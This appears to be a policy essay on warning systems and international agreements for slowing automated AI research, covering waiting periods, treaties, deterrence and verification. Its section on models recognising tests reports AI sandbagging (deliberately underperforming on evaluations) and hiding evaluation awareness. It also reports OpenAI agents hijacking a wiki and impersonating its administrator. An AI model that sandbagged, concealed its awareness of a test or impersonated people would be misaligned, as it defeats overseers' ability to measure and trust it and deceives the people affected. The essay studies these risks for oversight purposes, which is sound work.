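Real cases of this kind are rare, so Chan and colleagues recommend war games and cite three examples. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research investments, and a facilitator works out the consequences. In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising and that weak cybersecurity often mattered. Players reached international agreements, but these were hard to sustain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

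The facilitators drew these lessons from games they had helped to design, so the rules may have shaped the results. A game that covers years of AI development in a few hours also can't show whether a government would need three days or three weeks to issue an order. It is more useful for showing how governments and companies might react to each other.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which players take roles such as government leaders, company executives and AI systems. The group drew on about 25 of these exercises when writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Because the exercise assumes fast progress, it can show how people might behave during an intelligence explosion but is not evidence that one will happen. RAND's March 2026 exercise dealt with a cyber surprise, which is much closer to what officials faced in December.

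To measure response times, an exercise would have to run in roughly real time, with officials sending actual documents to the offices that would receive them in a real case. Otherwise participants can skip the legal review and the search for the right official, steps that may account for much of the delay.

### What buys time

Developers can also give governments more time by slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against the idea.

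Anthropic then took two steps of its own, which Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first was to delay its next model's pretraining (the main and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

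Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods for when training starts. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure its next model, which may matter more than the two or three days.

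Anthropic's other step is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. With Lifland's estimates for earlier milestones, the results are:

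| Waiting period, if developers keep it up | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Both analyses use the same model, so their findings are not independent, and Lifland says his medians come from wide ranges. He also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The effects are limited because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

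Critics think the waiting periods are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI goes through six more generations once runaway improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would provide much less time. Lifland thinks many years may be necessary, which would probably require international coordination. He would prefer companies to pause automated research now.

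A waiting period also has a benefit that these estimates don't capture: it gives a government time to examine a new model before it is used to build the next one, which is when examination is most needed. If the developer reports each new model by day 7, and certification and an order take another 33 days, the government can finish on day 40 of a 60-day wait, before the model has done any capabilities research. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, officials might have only a week after the report arrived, too little for even the faster certifications in this year's cases. The 60-day wait would therefore suit a warning system well even if it postponed superintelligence by only four months.

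A waiting period works only if the government learns about models when developers finish training them, and if small upgrades also start a new waiting period. Otherwise, a company could accelerate by improving its existing model every week without ever having to wait again.

### Preparing before the warning

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures in advance, and the 40-day example shows how much time this could save. Suppose examiners already work inside the developer, and lawyers have drafted an order under a power Congress has granted. The report might take one day, certification ten and the decision one. The response would then take 12 days instead of 40. At ten times today's pace, the developer would make 120 days' worth of progress in that time instead of 400.

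Amodei's proposed law would provide several of these pieces. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could also block internal training and deployment through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports all of this, but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Faster procedures would mainly let officials start examining the evidence weeks sooner, but would not remove that uncertainty.

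Some preparations help even if the danger takes an unexpected form. Standards bodies developed post-quantum cryptography because they feared quantum computers. When AI found weaknesses in today's encryption first, a replacement already existed. Martin reports Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

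## Could a milestone set off talks or an agreement between states?

A government can slow the developers in its own country, but not those elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It estimates that if both countries paused and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This is a good reason for states to decide in advance what they would do together after a warning.

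States could attach three different duties to a milestone. Under a notice duty, a state whose developer crosses the milestone must tell the others, much as the 1986 convention requires after a nuclear accident. Under a duty to talk, states must meet by a deadline after the crossing, but need not agree on anything. Under standby limits, the crossing brings into force restrictions that states have already negotiated, such as a cap on training compute.

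A duty to talk can work with a fairly vague milestone, because delegates can argue about the evidence when they meet, and a false alarm wastes a few days of their time. Standby limits could idle data centres worth billions of dollars, so states would want a precise milestone and strong proof. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests nobody can yet supply that proof for research automation.

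States can also ignore a duty to talk. Since 1990 the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American countries, has let any member ask another to explain unusual military activity, with a reply due within 48 hours. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask about Russian troops near its border. Russia did not reply in time, though its failure to reply was itself informative.

### Why promise now and act later

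Governments that disagree about how likely a milestone is can still sign the same agreement if its limits apply only once someone reaches the milestone. Suppose four months of limits would cost a country $100 billion. A government that puts the chance of reaching the milestone at one in ten would expect the agreement to cost $10 billion, whereas immediate limits would cost the full $100 billion. A government that thinks the milestone is nearly certain would expect to pay more, but it would also have more reason to want the limits.

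Each side can also make its own restraint depend on the other's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale among AI companies, where no single lab can slow down alone without losing ground. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a way around this, in which developers would all pause certain work if one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and would investigate before resuming. Antitrust law was one of the main obstacles, but it would not stop governments from making a similar arrangement.

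But a shared condition would affect the two sides differently. IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months, so an American company would probably cross first. If a crossing bound only the country where it happened, the United States would be promising to slow down alone. If it bound both countries, the effect would depend on the kind of limit. Under a rule that halved the pace of progress everywhere, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up while American developers waited. The United States would therefore tend to prefer a limit on pace and China a ceiling, and they would have to choose before either knew how much the lead would be worth.

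### Why a state might break its promise

The temptation to cheat grows once the limits take effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the head start from secret research is worth 10 to a government if nobody notices, and that the government loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If automated research makes the same head start worth 60, cheating is worthwhile whenever that chance is below three in four. Inspections that were good enough when states signed the agreement could therefore be far too weak when its limits take effect.

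Friedman's broader objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can help show that a state has broken an obligation but doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's declarations about chips, and trust that the other side won't use inspections to spy.

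This is a strong argument against expecting an agreement to last for decades, but a weaker one against a short agreement. If a standby limit held for a year before someone broke it, governments would still have had a year to secure and examine models, provided that the cheat did not gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

### Four plans and their triggers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. A developer that trained a model above a set amount of compute would face audits of the model, its information security and its governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if they found the risks unacceptable.

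The plans in the review set their first thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The review includes AI development only as one of several dangerous capabilities that evaluators might test for. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, which matters a great deal when an evaluation could stop a company's work. They discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to identify what evidence would persuade policymakers and then design tests to produce it. For research automation, such a test might compare how far an AI system and a team of human researchers could each improve a model with the same compute.

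Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that states make an agreement without waiting for a milestone. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 such chips would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and states would adopt it in stages.

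Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so they would consider an agreement reached after that milestone too late. If AI systems could then produce substantially superhuman successors within months, negotiators might not have time to arrange a meeting. This is the best argument against waiting for full automation before starting talks, but it isn't an argument against requiring states to talk at a much earlier milestone. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the US lead, forgo some useful capabilities and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist.

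The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a middle course called Plan A, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, compares it to an arms-control deal that slows the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continues. According to an unsigned online summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips, allow rapid growth in the early 2030s, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI matched human geniuses. The pause depends on a capability milestone, but the monitoring has to be in place years before. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not yet exist.

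*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, describes a form of deterrence that requires no agreement between states. They argue that a state which saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would threaten to sabotage the project, and might carry out the threat. It could start with spying and covert interference in a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want such threats to deter fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", among other developments.

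| Plan | Trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Training compute above a threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Audits, then a pause | A network of safety institutes |
| Staged halt | The agreement itself, with limits at 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Monitoring, then prohibition | A council that the US and China lead |
| Plan A | A US–China deal, then AI that matches human geniuses | Chip tracking, then a pause | The two governments |
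| Deterrence | A rival's apparent bid for dominance | Threats, then sabotage | Each state for itself |

Deterrence depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing, and research automation is hard to see. Unlike a missile test, which is visible from space, AI agents improving a training method look like any other data-centre work from outside the building. METR could not precisely determine the pace at Anthropic after eleven weeks of cooperation from the company, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. Its government might attack a company that had not reached the milestone, or miss one that had.

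If states think this way, they have a reason to agree on milestones even if they don't trust each other, because each would want to know what the other might treat as a provocation. Scher and colleagues also include incentives for a first strike among the dangers that could justify slowing AI down.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Reuters counted more than 1,100 signatures that day, and Willison gives a total of 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that industry and governments may need to buy time, but that competition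 discourages any one company or country from slowing down first.

The AI leaders make one request, that the US government support work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also reports this request.

The signatories include people who would have to carry out a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

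The signatories asked for a way to slow AI down, but they did not choose a milestone for using it or say who would judge whether that milestone had been reached, which countries would have to take part, or how much slower AI should go and for how long. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one commenter who calls the stated aims "a little vague" and would rather list specific uses for the extra time, such as developing much better methods for understanding how models work inside.

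The vagueness probably attracted signatures, because a person who wants a ten-year halt can sign, and so can one who wants a way to stop in an emergency and hopes never to use it. The number of signatures shows wide support inside the industry for building the tools, but since signers may want such different things, it is not evidence of support for any of the four plans.

### What governments have agreed

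American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration, which supports Friedman's worry about new leaders.

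Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led the US and Chinese governments to discuss AI again. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Trump and Xi then agreed to start talks between their governments (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

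In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House fact sheet does not define "incident". The White House announcement also uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". This difference in vocabulary would matter if the two governments tried to define a milestone.

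An "incident" would ordinarily mean something like an AI agent breaking into a foreign bank. A doubling in the pace of a company's research would not count, so the channel may have the same gap as most of the reporting laws. The dialogue also has a political limit, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

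Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,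 2026), and new American curbs on AI chips were straining the relationship (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

Other governments have come closer to proposing a trigger for talks. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, listed leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. These countries ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last of these functions would be at least the beginning of a duty to talk.

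The leaders did not say which capabilities they had in mind. The Finnish list also lacks the countries with the most to disclose, including the United States, China and Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

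No government has yet put a research automation milestone into any of these texts. The letter's signatories named the danger but did not specify a level of automation. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, and a milestone would fit naturally there. The two governments could start by agreeing that the incident channel also covers a large, unexplained rise in the pace of a developer's research.

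### Would telling a rival speed up the race?

A rival that sees a notice learns that it is behind. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and then double their pace, while Chinese developers' pace stays the same. After eight months, the lead has grown to 16 months of Chinese progress. A Chinese leader who learned of the doubling would have reason to spend more, steal more or, if the deterrence account is right, prepare to sabotage the American project. The leader would also learn that the method works, which is useful even without the details.

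At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb from his spies, and according to Marshal Zhukov, Stalin and his foreign minister decided that evening to speed up the Soviet programme. Truman had disclosed the milestone without offering talks on joint control or anything else that would have given the Soviet Union a reason to slow down.

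The objection is weaker in the American case because much of the information has already been disclosed. Anthropic publishes how much of its research Claude leads, METR has published its estimate of a near-doubling, and Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold. An official notice on the same facts would add little beyond confirmation. The objection is much stronger for an advance that a company has kept entirely secret, which is also the kind a warning system most needs to catch.

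Saying nothing has risks too, because rivals who can't see each other's progress may assume the worst. Around 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had only a handful, but the belief helped justify a large American build-up.

Supporters of notices can reply that states should use confidential channels. These keep the news from third countries, investors and the public, so leaders face less pressure to respond at once, but the rival receiving the message still learns of the lead. The sender can limit what else it reveals, for example by giving the date it crossed the milestone and the security measures in place but not its research methods. States could also exchange reports on fixed dates whether or not anything had happened, so that the arrival of a message would not itself cause alarm. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint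 that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

A joint threshold does more than disclosure alone, because it attaches a duty for both sides to the disclosure. If two countries have agreed to hold talks within ten days of either one crossing the threshold, the leader gets talks in return for disclosing, and the follower learns of the gap and gets a chance to influence what happens next. Anonymous reporting would not achieve this, because if a neutral body announced only that one of the two countries had crossed, the country that hadn't would know it was the other.

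Talks should also start from an early milestone with a low threshold, which developers in both countries are likely to reach within a few months of each other. Reaching it would reveal less about the lead than a tripling of the pace of research that only the front-runner could manage. The two sides could use the talks to work out later milestones.

The most useful reply is to prepare verification before anyone needs it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that near-term research and policy work can reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. One promising method is privacy-preserving computation, which could let an inspector confirm a fact about a company's work without seeing the underlying data. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark still expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control,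 according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?*.

Research automation is especially hard to verify. The inspectors in Scher and colleagues' plan would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. AI agents that do research are existing models, so this check would not distinguish them from agents that serve customers. Limits on the size of training runs leave another gap, since the compute for one run of 10^26 operations is enough for 10,000 experiments of 10^22 each. Scher and colleagues try to close these gaps with their ban on dangerous research, which is harder to police than the number of chips.

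Inspectors could still learn something from cruder facts, such as how many chips a company has and how it divides them between customers and its own research. They could use those figures to estimate the most automated research the company could be doing, but not the actual amount. That might be enough to support a duty to talk, but probably not standby limits.

Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop, according to the plan's unsigned summary. In Chan and colleagues' central estimate, AI progress reaches ten times its starting pace about 17 months after full automation. If states waited for full automation before starting work on verification, they might have no inspection tools until the fastest part of the acceleration was under way. They can start now without disclosing who is ahead, because testing inspection methods on an ordinary data centre reveals nothing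 about the research in a secret one.

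## How could a warning system fail?

A warning system for automated AI research can fail in five ways. A developer may cross a milestone without anyone noticing, or may notice and not report it. Officials may not believe the warning, or may believe it and do nothing. The system may also raise a false alarm.

| Failure | Usual cause | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed unseen | Slow change, narrow measures, uncovered developers or unreliable tests | A fixed baseline, and examiners who see everyday research |
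| Seen but not reported | Silence costs the company less than disclosure | Scheduled reports and a protected channel for staff |
| Reported but disbelieved | Missing evidence and doubts about motive | Forecasts and standards of proof that officials record beforehand |
| Believed but nothing follows | Nobody has a duty to act | A deadline to act or explain |
| False alarm | Real onsets are rare and measurements are noisy | A second, independent indicator |

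### Crossing a milestone unseen

Acceleration may have no sharp beginning. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people imagine self-improvement as starting on the day somebody gets it working, but that the real change seemed much more gradual. Suppose a developer's pace rises by 15% every quarter, and an alert is set to go off if it rises by 50% in a single quarter. The pace would double in five quarters without setting off the alert.

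Anthropic's own crossing was of this kind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for doubled progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, but a government that tested models one at a time would have found no crossing. There is also no agreed date for the crossing, since METR thought the models of mid-July, almost four months earlier, might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The remedy is to compare each quarter with the same fixed period in the past, and to let a certifier report that a crossing happened within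 a range of dates.

Progress can also happen where nobody is measuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to register further gains. A company could get much more research out of an unchanged model by using better software to coordinate agents, which a test of the model alone would miss. Developers can also overlook problems in their own monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in the same August report that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A warning system therefore needs both fixed indicators and examiners who can ask staff open questions about what has changed.

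A warning system could also miss developers that its rules don't cover. ARI's plan would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. A company that spent $60 million on training and $300 million on running agents, perhaps using a model licensed from another developer, would fall outside the plan however much of its research it had automated. Basing the threshold on all the compute a company uses for research, whether to train models or to run them, would close most of this gap. Cloud providers could report customers that exceeded the threshold.

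### When a model recognises the test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognises a test may instead use that knowledge to cheat, which would make its score overstate its ability.

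Models have become good at recognising tests and seldom mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, cites the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who searched its transcripts for stated suspicions would miss nearly every case.

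A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on it. Much of the evidence for sandbagging comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to underperform or gave it a reason to. Still, because sandbagging is possible, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score still shows that the model has the ability, provided evaluators have ruled out cheating. This is a problem for Davidson's test of whether a model can do research tasks alone, because the test's main virtue was that a failure would be reassuring.

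Evaluators have few good ways to detect sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries one that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing will get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 attempts, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But the small models in the study, when told to underperform, tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the first option also gets about 25, the same score as a model that doesn't know the answers. Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model, but that requires access to its weights.

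A better check is to compare test results with everyday work. If a model fails a set of research tasks but staff rely on it for the same kind of task, something is wrong with the test. Only people inside the company can make this comparison. When METR agreed in May that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, part of its evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. That reasoning works when a model has many outside users who could report what it does, but not when the model is used only inside the company.

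### Gaming the numbers

A company can change its figures without changing its research. Suppose researchers and agents at Northlake, the fictional developer from the earlier example, complete 200 tasks a month. Agents do 90 of them with only high-level supervision, so the share of autonomous work is 45%.

Northlake could change the share of tasks counted as done by agents without changing what the agents do. If a trigger at 40% would bring in examiners, Northlake could ask staff to approve a short plan halfway through 20 of the agents' 90 tasks, then reclassify those 20 as work with close human involvement. The share would fall from 45% to 35%. If Northlake wanted to impress investors instead, it could split each of the 90 tasks in two. Agents would then do 180 tasks out of 290, or 62%.

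Anthropic's headline figure depends on which work it labels as led by Claude. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. There is no sign of manipulation, but Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. If they did shift, outsiders would need the underlying records to tell whether the work had changed or only the labels.

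Human review is even easier to relabel. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If a rule required people to review 90% of important changes, a company under this pressure could comply by approving them as a formality.

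Regulators can make relabelling harder by fixing the unit of measurement, preferably the hours people would once have spent on the work, since splitting a task doesn't change the total. Auditors could reclassify a random sample of tasks from the raw logs. A company that changed a definition would report under both the old and new ones for a year. Examiners could test whether review is real by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

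### Seeing a crossing and keeping quiet

Companies have withheld embarrassing information about their agents before. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began to impersonate one of its administrators, using an account name with a lookalike Cyrillic letter. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), the public learned of this only in September, and OpenAI had apparently known for many months. A speedup in research would be easier to conceal because it would leave no hijacked website for outsiders to find.

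Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and within about a week told them that it had done so. It was about to sell shares to the public, and companies doing so face serious legal trouble if their prospectus leaves out something important. This supports ARI's idea of modelling notices on securities filings. But the disclosure was written for investors, and developers that aren't selling shares don't face the same pressure.

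Scheduled reports help because a company that must file every quarter would have to lie to hide that it had passed a milestone, while one that chooses when to file could just wait. Staff are another safeguard, and some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected insiders to leak milestones. A legal right to tell the certifier directly would let employees raise the alarm without giving research secrets to competitors.

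Protecting the company is more contentious. The Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), insists in *We must pressure AI companies* that governments must not build "a liability shield" for AI developers. Moran's ban on using a report as evidence would be narrower than a general shield. It would encourage more candid reports, but it would also make some lawsuits harder to win, which is a real drawback.

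### Hearing a warning and not believing it

METR's finding surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Officials who follow the subject less closely would have found the finding even harder to accept.

Officials' response would also depend on whom they asked for advice. In Field and colleagues' interviews, company researchers said they discussed self-improvement regularly at work, while a doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors. An official who showed the same notice to a professor and a company scientist could easily get opposite answers, and each adviser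 could plausibly explain why the other was biased.

METR's assessment also gave people reason to doubt it because parts were redacted and because, as Salvaggio emphasises, it came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. Neither makes the estimate wrong, but officials can't be expected to rely on evidence they haven't seen.

Letting cleared officials see the unredacted evidence would deal with part of the problem. Before any notice arrives, governments could also ask their advisers to write down how fast they expect research to be going in six months and what result would change their minds. Otherwise, advisers can later say that they expected the new figure, or that it proves nothing. Greenblatt's forecast, for example, showed that METR's estimate was well outside what an informed observer had expected.

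### Believing a warning and doing nothing

No law required governments to respond when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, so what followed was mostly up to Anthropic. The company later delayed its next model and adopted a short waiting period for new ones, but it could reverse either decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals unless it automated its research. The six-week delay suggests he was a little too pessimistic, but a company whose business plan depends on automated research is unlikely to choose to stop that research for long.

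Researchers may assume that somebody else will step in. Participants in seven of the interviews in Field and colleagues' study suggested that government might prevent a company from keeping a research-capable model to itself, and one predicted that the FBI would raid the company. Officials may expect companies to keep promises that the companies have since weakened. Even an organisation with clear authority may avoid using it, as WHO's long hesitation over Ebola showed. A deadline to act or explain, like the one suggested earlier for reallocation and halts, would at least require someone to justify not acting.

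### How many alarms would be real?

Ordinary events such as a new data centre, a hiring spree or a slow year in the baseline can cause false alarms. False alarms matter more than one might expect because self-sustaining acceleration will probably begin only rarely. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter that such an acceleration begins. A trigger catches 90% of these onsets, but it also goes off by mistake in 5% of the other quarters. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 onsets, and the trigger would catch 18 of them. It would also give 49 false alarms in the other 980 quarters. So 18 of the 67 alarms would be real, or about 27%, even though the trigger is right at least 90% of the time in both kinds of quarter.

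Now add a second indicator that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. A government could respond when either one goes off or wait for both:

| Rule | Onsets caught (of 20) | Onsets missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Either of two | 19.8 | 0.2 | 95.6 | 17% |
| Both of two | 16.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 87% |

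Waiting for both indicators makes an alarm far more believable but nearly doubles the number of missed onsets. It may also delay the alarm. If the second indicator arrives three months after the first, the pace of research could go from double to triple in the meantime, according to Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

The improvement depends on the two indicators making errors independently. If both use the same company's data, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the number of false alarms falls only to 24.5. About 40% of alarms would then be real, instead of 87%.

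People's prior beliefs matter just as much. Someone who puts the chance of an onset at 0.5% per quarter should think that only 8% of single-indicator alarms are real, while someone who puts it at 10% should think that 67% are. Two sensible officials could therefore agree on the trigger's accuracy and still disagree about whether to act on an alarm.

A 27% chance is too low to justify halting a company's research, but it is more than thirteen times the chance before the alarm. That is a good reason to send in examiners, especially since this trigger would produce a false alarm only about once in five years. Officials should want both indicators before ordering a halt.

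### The case for limits now

Some critics think the whole approach is too slow. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. His statement doesn't discuss triggers, but other people's forecasts suggest why a trigger might come too late. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

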